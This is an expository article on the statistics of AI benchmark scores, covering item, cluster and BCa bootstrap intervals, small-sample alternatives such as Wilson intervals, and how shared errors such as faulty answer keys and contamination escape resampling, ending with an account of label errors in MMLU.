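# Bootstrap confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores and the shared errors they do not measure

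## What a benchmark score estimates and how resampling its items gives an interval

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring each response. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and track progress. Some papers report a confidence interval with the score, a range meant to show how precise the score is. A common way to compute this range is the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The analyst draws thousands of resampled data sets from the original one and measures how much the result varies among them.

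For a benchmark, resampling usually means redrawing the test's own questions. The interval measures the error that comes from having these questions on the test and not others. It does not measure shared error, which comes from a fault the questions have in common, such as a bad answer key (the list of answers that count as correct) or contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data).

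### Two readings of the same 75%

An item is a question or task together with its scoring rule. A model that gets 150 of 200 items right scores 75%, but people usually care about more than those 200 items. Someone who looks up a score on a mathematics benchmark wants to know how well the model does mathematics of that sort, including problems that are not on the test. The target quantity, which the score is meant to estimate, is then the model's average score over all such problems.

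Miller (2024) supposes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a benchmark's items were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen super-population of questions. The model has a true mean score μ over that population. If it scores 75% on 200 items, 75% is an estimate of μ, and the difference between the two is sampling error. Another 200 items from the same population might have given 73% or 78%.

On the other reading, the score describes only these 200 items, not a larger pool they were drawn from, so the error from sampling items is zero by definition. If the model also gives the same answers every time, 75% is exact and the interval should have zero width. If its answers vary from run to run, the only uncertainty is about how it would score if it answered the same items again.

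*How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026), an Australian benchmark, explicitly treats its test as fixed. Its bootstrap keeps every item and resamples only the model's repeated answers, 20 per item in one task and ten per cell in another. The resulting intervals cover variation in those answers and do not extend to new monitoring sites.

Which reading is right depends on what the score is for. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, grants that the fixed reading suits a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a list of famous open problems where solving one is the goal. Elsewhere Wang rejects it. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both always answer the same way. On the fixed reading, B is certainly better. But if each question had an even chance of being one that A gets right,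 A's count would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so a lead of two would not be unusual. For this reason Wang faults the 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working in a command line, for basing its intervals only on repeated runs.

### The item bootstrap, step by step

On the super-population reading, the ideal way to learn how much the score varies would be to draw many fresh sets of 200 items from the pool and test the model on each. Nobody can do that. The item bootstrap substitutes the 200 observed items for the pool:

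1. Write down the item scores: 150 ones and 50 zeros.
2. Draw 200 items at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items turn up twice or more. On average about 73 do not turn up at all.
3. Compute the mean of the new set. One draw might contain 146 ones and give 73%.
4. Do this several thousand times and keep all the means.
5. Sort them and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The middle 95% of the means lies between these two values, and they are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

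The interval here is about 69% to 81%. In this case, it can be calculated without a computer. Each draw in step 2 has a 75% chance of being a one, and the draws are independent, so the number of ones follows a binomial distribution with mean 150 and standard deviation √(200 × 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 6.1 items, or 3.1 percentage points.

That is also what the textbook formula gives. For items scored 0 or 1, the standard error of the mean (the typical size of its sampling error) is

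SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.031,

where s̄ is the score and n the number of items. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 69.0% to 81.0%, with a half-width (the distance from the score to either end) of 6 points. The bootstrap and the formula agree because both measure the spread of the same 200 numbers. Miller therefore regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for a plain mean with many items, and would save it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. It does earn its keep with scores that are not averages, where a formula may be awkward or missing.

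*TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with Earth-system data, uses the popular item bootstrap in a typical way. It resamples the items 2,000 times, reports a percentile interval, and avoids counting the separate steps inside one task as independent evidence. Redrawing the items only makes sense if the benchmark could have contained other items, so it is safer to read the interval as covering that possibility, even though the paper's term for it, "finite-benchmark uncertainty", might suggest a fixed test. Other versions of the bootstrap include the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups of related items, and the residual bootstrap, which redraws the gaps between a fitted model and the observed scores.

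The "95%" describes the method over many uses. If many analysts each drew their own 200 items from the pool and computed an interval, about 95% of those intervals should contain μ. The share that actually contain μ is the method's coverage. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), which measures the effect of extra reasoning effort on 30 items, notes beside its own intervals that the confidence level is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

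*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) includes a benchmark version of the theorem that justifies bootstrap intervals. As the number of items grows, the spread of the resampled means around the observed mean approaches the spread of the observed mean around the true one, so the coverage of percentile intervals approaches its stated level. The proof assumes that the items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is a separate random draw from the same pool. The theorem also holds only in the limit of many items, and both conditions cause problems in practice.

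The same method can compare two models, and the comparison is more precise when it uses the fact that both answered the same items. Suppose a second model gets 156 of the 200 items right, 3 points more than the first. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the difference a standard error of 4.2 points. A paired comparison instead takes the difference on each item and resamples those differences. If only the second model was right on 20 items and only the first on 14, the standard error falls to 2.9 points, because the items that both models got right or both got wrong have a difference of zero. The interval, from roughly −3 to +9 points, still includes zero. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the variance formula and the older sign test all give essentially the same answer to this question.

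### What the "bias correction" in BCa corrects

The percentile interval works best when the resampled scores are spread evenly around the observed score, but they are often skewed. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same resamples but takes its endpoints from different percentiles, which are calculated using a bias correction and an acceleration constant.

The first, z₀, comes from the share of resampled scores that fall below the observed score, counting ties as half. An even split gives z₀ = 0; otherwise z₀ is the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. The other number, a, is the "acceleration". It reflects how the standard error changes as the true value changes, and one estimates it by leaving out each item in turn and measuring the skew of the resulting scores. Writing Φ for the function that turns a normal z-value into a percentile,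 the lower end of the interval sits at percentile

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) ),

and the upper end at the same expression with +1.96 in place of −1.96. When z₀ and a are both zero, this gives back the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For a score of 150 correct out of 200, both numbers are about −0.014. The ends of the interval move to roughly the 2.1st and 97.0th percentiles, which shifts it from 69.0–81.0% to about 68.5–80.5%, or one item lower at each end. The correction makes little difference for a plain average on a test of this size.

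It can matter a good deal for other statistics. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) bootstrapped a coefficient of agreement between rankings of models in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, and two of their percentile intervals did not contain the observed coefficient. Almost all the resampled values fell on one side of the observed value, which is the kind of displacement z₀ measures.

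The "bias" in BCa's name is the estimator's tendency, over repeated draws from the same pool, to fall more often on one side of its target than the other, not bias in the test. BCa computes both z₀ and a entirely from the observed item scores. Suppose a faulty answer key raises every item's score by five points. The observed score and every resampled score also rise by five points, so the share of resampled scores below the observed score and the skew don't change. BCa therefore returns the same interval, shifted up by five points, with the error uncorrected.

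### Several answers to the same item

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can get an item right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Miller writes the score on item i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the model's average score on that item over endless attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. If the analyst asks each item K times and averages the answers, the variance of the overall score is

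Var = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n,

where Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and E[σ²] is the average variance of a single attempt. Repetition shrinks only the answer randomness. The part that comes from the choice of items stays until somebody adds items.

How much repetition helps depends on the relative size of the two parts. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

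Success rates on real items cluster more at the extremes, since a model tends to get many items nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution for a model with mean accuracy p, fits the measured success rates well. Under that curve, item choice and answer randomness each contribute half the variance of a single score. In the 200-item example, ten answers per item would therefore reduce the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.3, and further answers could not reduce it below 2.2.

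Most of Wang's measurements concern differences between two models on the same items, where much of the variation in difficulty cancels and answer randomness looms larger:

- On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, the standard error from item choice was typically less than half of that from answer randomness.
- On SWE-bench Verified, 500 software-repair tasks, it was about one sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint.
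- On HumanEval, 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer each. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

One should not carry these ratios over to the interval around a single score, in which differences in difficulty do not cancel.

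Miller advises against removing the answer randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. In the evenly spread example, on a true-or-false test, a temperature of zero rounds every chance of success to 0 or 1. This removes the answer randomness but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers does not reduce Var(x). Wang's data on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, show something similar in the paired setting. Most of the noise came from the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the items at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

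The worst mistake with repeated answers is to pool them as if they were independent. Ten answers to each of 200 items make 2,000 answers, and using 2,000 as the sample size gives a standard error of 1.0 point and a half-width of 1.9. Under the even split above, the right half-width is about 4.5, because the ten answers to one item share that item's difficulty and are not separate draws from the pool. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their models 30 times on each of 225 items at temperature zero, where the answers barely changed. They calculate that pooling would have inflated the sample from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The simple remedy is to average within each item and then resample whole items with all their answers.

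### Small tests

Two hundred items are enough for the methods above to agree to within half a point. Many current benchmarks are much smaller, often because hard, expert-written tasks are expensive to make. One round of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, has 15 problems.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals on small simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96-standard-errors formula.) They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), giving 80,000 simulated benchmarks in total. They then computed intervals for each benchmark by several methods, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap, and counted how often each method's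 interval contained the true accuracy.

The formula and the bootstrap both fell short of their stated coverage. At 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues plot the bootstrap's coverage as curves, which also run below the target, and its coverage for very small benchmarks can be calculated from their design. When the true accuracy is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every count of correct answers from 0 to N is equally likely too. If a model gets every item right or every item wrong, all the resamples are identical, and the interval shrinks to a single point that misses the true accuracy. This happens in 2 out of every N + 1 data sets. With three items, that is half of them, and the other half give intervals from 0% to 100%, so the "95%" interval has 50% coverage. With ten items, the coverage cannot exceed 82%,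 and adding up all eleven possible counts puts it at about 78%.

Bowyer and colleagues found these collapses outside simulations, with zero-width bootstrap intervals among published results on the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II. The underlying limit, as *The Price of Thinking* puts it, is that resampling "cannot create an event that no observed item contains".

For a single accuracy, the same paper recommends either of two replacements. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. It computes the standard error from θ rather than the score, so a perfect score no longer implies a standard error of zero. The Beta-Bernoulli interval, which is Bayesian, starts with all accuracies equally likely, updates on S correct answers out of N to get a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and takes the middle 95%. Both intervals stayed close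 to their stated coverage in the simulations, even on the smallest tests. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an older exact method, never falls below its stated coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

| Method | 150 of 200 correct | 15 of 15 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Formula (score ± 1.96 SE) | 69.0–81.0% | 100–100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.0–81.0% | 100–100% |
| BCa bootstrap | 68.5–80.5% | undefined |
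| Wilson | 68.6–80.5% | 79.6–100% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 68.6–80.5% | 79.4–99.8% |

The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian interval, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the true accuracies from narrower ranges. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small data sets, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem shrank fairly quickly as items were added.

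*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, has 15 cases with several records each and computes its intervals by resampling whole cases. In a newer simulation using data of the same shape, the 95% percentile interval covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for the small number of cases, covered it 93% to 95% of the time and was one to three points wider at each end. The percentile interval's shortfall is worth fixing and easy to fix, but it would seldom change a conclusion.

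### Are the items ever random draws?

Every method in the table assumes that the items are random draws from the pool of interest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete survey of whether benchmarks meet this assumption. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and recorded, among other things, how each one chose its items.

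Random sampling, in which the makers define a space of tasks and pick from it at random, was at least part of the method in 17.1% of the benchmarks and the only method in 7.0%. Targeted sampling, in which the makers deliberately choose items to cover a space, was at least part of the method in 55.2%, and 46.2% filtered a larger set by fixed rules. Convenience sampling, or taking whatever data sets were at hand, was the only method in 12.3% and part of the method in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

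The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies publish on their own. A second reading of 46 papers showed only moderate agreement between reviewers, but the percentages could change considerably without affecting the overall conclusion. As an example of what goes wrong, Bean and colleagues cite the AIME, which doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that borrows its problems contains few of the large numbers on which language models struggle, so its score would not predict how a model does on them. Resampling the borrowed problems only produces more sets with easy numbers.

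Papers that report a bootstrap interval rarely state the assumption behind it, but *PersistBench* (2026) does. The benchmark tests whether assistants with long-term memory bring up stored facts where they do not belong. Its appendix describes a standard item bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. It states that the method relies on the entries being "independent and identically distributed", and that under this assumption the prompts are a representative sample of the broader domain.

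Another appendix describes how the prompts were made for cross-domain leakage, the paper's name for stored facts turning up in answers on unrelated subjects. A search program wrote 875 scenarios, using three models' responses to steer towards scenarios that would make other models fail too. The developers tried these out on three further models and removed near-duplicates, which left 251. Human checkers cut the number to 204, and the benchmark uses 200. The 200 can perhaps be treated as a random sample of what this pipeline could produce. But the pipeline deliberately searches for scenarios that cause failures, so being representative of its output is very different from being representative of what users ask. The developers measured part of this gap by comparing subsets of 72 scenarios from before and after the try-out stage. Five models had a failure rate that was on average 15 points higher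 on the later subset. By comparison, the published interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main results runs from 18% to 30% around a failure rate of 24%, a half-width of 6 points.

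## Which errors resampling can show and which it cannot

A deliberate search for failures, like the one behind PersistBench, changes the pool that the items come from. Many benchmarks break the i.i.d. assumption in a milder way, because their items come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions, and a model that can't solve a problem in German will probably fail at it in Thai too. The item bootstrap redraws these questions as if they were independent, so its interval is too narrow. Resampling can fix this, because the analyst knows which items belong together and has many groups to compare.

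### Items that come in groups

Miller borrows a tool from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. Call each passage, or each problem with its translations, a cluster, and write s_{i,c} for the score on item i of cluster c. Then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two questions about one passage tend to be both above the average or both below it, their product is usually positive and the standard error grows. If the questions have nothing to do with each other, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

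Miller applied both formulas to Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. In the table, standard errors are in points, and the last column gives the number of independent items that would be as informative as the actual test. RACE-H is another reading-comprehension test, with only three or four questions per passage.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Worth in independent items |
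|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but tells us less about the average score.

A short formula explains these differences. Suppose every cluster has m items, each score has variance σ², and any two scores in a cluster have correlation ρ. The sum of one cluster's scores then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Adding up n/m independent clusters and dividing by n² gives

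Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ = 0 and m when ρ = 1, in which case each cluster counts as a single observation. For MGSM the variance ratio is (1.62/0.86)² ≈ 3.5, and with m = 10 this implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two translations of the same problem. For DROP the ratio is about 9.3, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.5, although the formula is only approximate because some passages have many more questions than others. Cluster size matters as much as correlation. With 100 items per cluster, a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by about six.

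The cluster bootstrap achieves the same result by resampling whole clusters. For MGSM, it draws 250 problems with replacement, takes all ten versions of each problem drawn, computes the mean, and repeats this a few thousand times. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a ready-made version in a Python library for comparing models. The bootstrap theorem in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* also holds for whole blocks of items, as long as the blocks are independent of one another. The number of clusters now has to be large, so a test with 5,000 questions about 12 documents is small because it has only 12 clusters.

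Some analyses do not make the adjustment. Wang omits it when measuring paired noise and lists the omission as a limitation. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed computer systems, resamples individual bugs to compute its intervals. Because bugs from the same system may be correlated, it also reports how the results change when one whole system is left out.

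### Redrawing subjects or languages

The choice of what to resample can decide whether a leaderboard has a clear order. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has 57 subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on 100 questions from each subject, with each question in 100 prompt wordings. They compared the models in pairs and used the results to calculate rank intervals. For example, a model significantly worse than two others and significantly better than nine could rank anywhere from third to sixth.

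Treating each combination of question and prompt as a separate unit gave 570,000 units and a distinct rank for every model. Treating each subject's average as a unit gave only 57, and the intervals overlapped enough that any of three models could be fourth. The average difference between any two models is the same in both analyses, but the spread it is compared with changes. Treating prompts as the units gave nearly every model a distinct rank, even with a random 57 of the 100 prompts, so the overlap comes from the subjects and not merely from having fewer units.

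The simple bootstrap can also fail for rank intervals when models are tied, a problem unrelated to grouping. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap rank intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% when some were. A tied model's interval has to include every place that the tied models share, and the bootstrap intervals were often too short to do so. Intervals based on pairwise tests covered the true ranks at least 98% of the time, both with and without ties.

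Redrawing subjects has just as large an effect on scores. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, ran six small open models on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. The usual formula gave half-widths of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Allowing subjects to vary within four broad domains raised them to between 3.3 and 5.3 points. Some of that increase occurs because the method uses an upper bound instead of a normal approximation. But a plain standard error computed from the 57 subject scores still gives half-widths of 2.5 to 4.4 points, three to five times those from the usual formula.

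Scores also vary more between languages than resampling within one language shows. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on XQuAD, a question-answering benchmark with parallel versions in several languages. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Resampling the questions within a language and drawing new answers from the model moved a score by about one point on average. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points.

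As with single items, whether the interval should include this variation depends on whether the target quantity is academic knowledge in general or just these 57 subjects. The analyst can calculate the larger figure only because MMLU covers more than one subject and XQuAD more than one language. An English-only benchmark gives no information about how much the score would change in another language, however many English questions it has.

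### When all the items share one origin

Most benchmarks have one answer key, one development team and one grading procedure. If any of these introduces an error, all the items belong to the same cluster. Setting m = n in the formula above gives

Var(s̄) = (1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the test grows. The second does not.

With only one cluster, the cluster methods fail by reporting no uncertainty at all. The sum of all the products in Miller's formula, including each item paired with itself, is then the square of Σ(sᵢ − s̄). Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is exactly zero. The cluster bootstrap draws the same cluster every time and returns an interval of zero width. An analyst would notice that something was wrong and go back to the item bootstrap, which estimates only the first term.

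Lin and colleagues derive the same split in a more general setting. They assume that the items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that they could be the start of an infinite sequence of such items. By de Finetti's theorem, the scores then behave like independent draws once some hidden common factor is fixed. The variance of that factor's effect equals the covariance between any two items. For an average of right-or-wrong scores, the bound on the total error contains a sampling term, 1/(4n), and a separate term for the common factor that does not depend on n. A single benchmark run yields only one value of the common factor, so the analyst needs other information to set the second term.

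### Proof that a shared shift leaves no trace

Write the recorded score on item i as

sᵢ = tᵢ + b + eᵢ.

Here tᵢ is the true score, the one the model would get with a faultless key and grader, and its average over the whole pool is μ. The shared shift b is the same for every item. The last part, eᵢ, is item noise that averages zero and is independent from item to item. The benchmark score is then s̄ = t̄ + b + ē, and its error is

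s̄ − μ = (t̄ − μ) + ē + b.

Adding items reduces the first two parts and leaves b as it was.

Now redraw the items. Let Nᵢ be the number of times item i turns up in one resample, so that the Nᵢ add up to n. The resampled mean is

s̄* = (1/n) Σ Nᵢsᵢ = (1/n) Σ Nᵢ(tᵢ + eᵢ) + b × (1/n) Σ Nᵢ = (1/n) Σ Nᵢ(tᵢ + eᵢ) + b.

If every item's score is shifted by the same amount b, each resampled mean s̄* and the observed mean s̄ also shift by b, so b cancels in the difference s̄* − s̄. The whole bootstrap distribution moves by b, but its spread and shape do not change.

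Adding the same error b to every item's score shifts both ends of a percentile interval by exactly b, for any number of items or resamples. A BCa interval shifts by the same amount, as in the earlier example of a five-point error. The ordinary standard error does not change, because b cancels in sᵢ − s̄. Resampling clusters instead of items also shifts the interval by b, because the item weights in each resample still add up to one.

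The difference s̄* − s̄ is a weighted sum of the item scores whose weights add up to zero, and Lin and colleagues prove that the common factor cancels out of every such sum. They use this to save money on testing by estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions. For any model, the score on a random 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions has at least a 95% probability of being within 1.54 points of the score on all of them. The guarantee covers only the distance to the full MMLU score, which includes the effects of any faults in MMLU.

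No analysis of the item scores alone can recover the shift b, because a true mean of 75% with no shift and a true mean of 72% with a shift of +3 points produce the same distribution of scores. Estimating b requires other evidence, such as a second answer key or a second grader.

### Errors that affect only some items

The equal shift in the proof is a simplification. On a test with right-or-wrong scoring, nothing can add 0.03 to each item. An average shift of three points means that three items in a hundred have the wrong score. Let dᵢ be the error on item i, which may be −1, 0 or +1. The benchmark score is off by the average error d̄, and the variance of the item scores becomes

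Var(s) = Var(t) + Var(d) + 2 Cov(t, d).

The bootstrap spread now does react to the errors, because they differ from item to item. But the distribution remains centred on a score that is off by d̄, and the change in spread can go either way:

- Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 items correctly, and the key is wrong on ten of those. The recorded score is 75% instead of 80%. The half-width goes from 5.5 to 6.0 points, which is an increase of half a point for an error of five.
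- Suppose instead that the model answers 140 items correctly and a lenient grader accepts ten wrong answers. The recorded score is again 75%, now five points too high. The half-width falls from 6.4 to 6.0 points.

Both cases end with 150 ones and 50 zeros, so they produce the same interval, 69% to 81%. With 10,000 items and the same rate of error, the interval would run from about 74.2% to 75.8%, far from both 80% and 70%.

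Item errors average out if they raise as many scores as they lower. Errors in an answer key seldom balance for a strong model, because it gives many correct answers that could be marked wrong and few wrong answers that could be marked right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets for images, text and audio. At that rate, a model that is right 90% of the time and rarely matches the wrong labels would lose about three percentage points.

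### More items, lower coverage

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% and each benchmark of a certain kind has one shared shift. Across benchmarks, the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation τ of 3 points. The developers of a particular benchmark do not know its shift.

With 200 items, the standard error is 3.06 points, so the nominal 95% interval extends 6.0 points either way. The shared error has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the score's actual standard deviation around the truth is √(3.06² + 3²) = 4.29 points. If both errors are normally distributed, the interval contains the true accuracy when a standard normal variable falls within 6.0/4.29 = 1.40 of zero, which happens 84% of the time. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.43 points and the half-width to 0.85, but the actual standard deviation is still 3.03. The ratio is then 0.28, and the interval contains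 the true accuracy 22% of the time.

| Items | Reported half-width | Half-width needed for 95% coverage | Actual coverage of the reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 5.9 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.27 | 5.9 | 7% |

The larger benchmark gives a better estimate, with a typical error of 3.0 points compared with 4.3 for the smaller one. But its reported half-width is one-seventh as large, so a reader who trusts the interval will be misled more by the larger benchmark. If a benchmark's shift is exactly 3 points, the interval would contain the true value about 83% of the time with 200 items and almost never with 10,000.

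A benchmark with this shift, which has a standard deviation of 3 points, cannot have a standard error below 3 points, however many items it has. A test without the shift would reach that precision with 208 items. The shift corresponds to a correlation between items of only ρ ≈ 0.005, far below the 0.28 for translations of one problem in MGSM. This small correlation matters because the entire benchmark is one cluster. With 10,000 items, the design effect is about 49.

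The value of 3 points for τ is illustrative, and the results depend heavily on it. If τ were 0.3 points, coverage would be 95% with 200 items and still about 89% with 10,000. Measured drops in coverage, such as those for Chatbot Arena's data, are therefore more useful than a general warning.

### When comparing two models removes the shift

People mostly use benchmarks to decide which model is better, and the case for trusting the intervals is much stronger for these comparisons. If a test lowers both models' scores by three points, the difference between them is still right. Wang compares this to an exam. A student who scored 60% last year may have had an easier exam than one who scored 50% this year, but the ten-point lead means more if both took the same exam.

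Let d_{A,i} and d_{B,i} be the errors on item i for models A and B. The error in the observed difference is its sampling error plus d̄_A − d̄_B. The shared error cancels exactly when

d̄_A = d̄_B,

that is, when the faults in the benchmark change both models' average scores by the same number of points. They need not affect the two models equally on every item.

A miscopied scoring formula that adds the same constant to everyone's score meets this condition. Random mistakes in an answer key come close. Suppose a share q of the items on a four-option test have the wrong key, that these items are no harder than the rest, and that a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. A model with true accuracy p then has an expected score of

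(1 − q)p + q(1 − p)/3 = q/3 + (1 − 4q/3)p.

The better model loses more points, so the losses don't fully cancel, but every gap shrinks by the same factor and the models stay in the same order. With 5% of the answer keys wrong, a true lead of 3 points becomes 2.8.

This is why noisy labels can be good enough for ranking. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to spend a fixed budget on labels of uneven quality when the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers. They proved that collecting one label each for more items is better than the usual practice of collecting several labels per item and taking the majority. In a related experiment, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built ImageNot, an image collection that matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but comes from a noisy web crawl. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning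 Benchmarks* reports that well-known vision architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both, and that the relative improvements from one to the next were also similar.

These results are reassuring for rankings, but the argument about answer keys assumes that the errors are unrelated to what a particular model does. Contamination violates this assumption. Suppose again that 5% of the keys are wrong. Model B has not seen the test. On the items with wrong keys, it gives the correct answer 70% of the time and the faulty one 10% of the time, so it loses 3.0 points. Model A has memorised the published answers. On the same items, it gives the faulty answer 80% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time, so it gains 3.5 points. These items therefore shift the comparison by 6.5 points in A's favour.

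Other errors fail the condition for similar reasons. A grader may score one model's style of answer higher. A prompt may require a format that one model handles badly. Developers may pick items because an earlier model got them wrong, which puts that model at a disadvantage against a newer model. Even a test that is too easy can fail the condition, because a model already near 100% can gain little from easier items.

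When the condition fails, the same proof applies to score differences. The leftover shift d̄_A − d̄_B moves the centre of the paired bootstrap distribution without widening the interval. If the two models' shifts each have standard deviation τ and their correlation is r, the leftover shift has standard deviation τ√(2(1 − r)). With τ = 3 points, this is 1.3 points at r = 0.9 and 3 points at r = 0.5, the same as for a single score.

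The earlier paired example had 200 items and a standard error of 2.9 points. A remaining shared error of 1.3 points would reduce the interval's coverage only from 95% to about 92%. With 10,000 items and the same rate of disagreement between the models, coverage would drop to 43%. Pairing reduces the sampling error, so any shared error that remains becomes a larger part of the total.

Pairing also requires that both models were given the same test in the same way, which readers of a published table often cannot check. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from the technical report on Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. Five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and three of those five were between 1.5 and 2.2 points. But readers cannot tell from the table whether all nine scores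 came from one testing set-up or some came from the developers' own reports. A two-point difference between set-ups could produce or hide gaps of that size, and the significance tests would not detect it.

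## MMLU: wrong answers in the official key

Even if all nine of those MMLU scores had come from one testing set-up, they would still depend on the same answer key, which contains some wrong answers. One question asks for a biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, that could affect how fast a population grows. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) explains that the ozone layer is not alive and that the right option is a sudden reduction in animal food. A model that chooses the right option is therefore marked wrong.

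### Where the questions and answers came from

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free websites, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The questions included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, undergraduate course questions, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The students gathered 15,908 four-option questions, about 14,000 of which make up the test.

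MMLU's answer key has one official letter per question, and a standard MMLU score counts how many of a model's answers match it. Testing another model, or asking for ten answers instead of one, does not correct the wrong letters in the key. The item bootstrap also keeps these errors, because it resamples each question together with its official letter.

Wrong answers in the key hardly mattered in 2020, because an error of a point or so was tiny compared with the gap between models and experts. GPT-3, the largest model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, scored 43.9%. The best model, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%, about 41 points below their estimate of 89.8% for experts.

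### What fourteen experts found

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic audit of MMLU. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in total, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They searched for each question's original source, compared its answer with MMLU's, and then decided for themselves whether to accept the key. Where they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on official websites.

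After weighting the subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have some fault:

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% |
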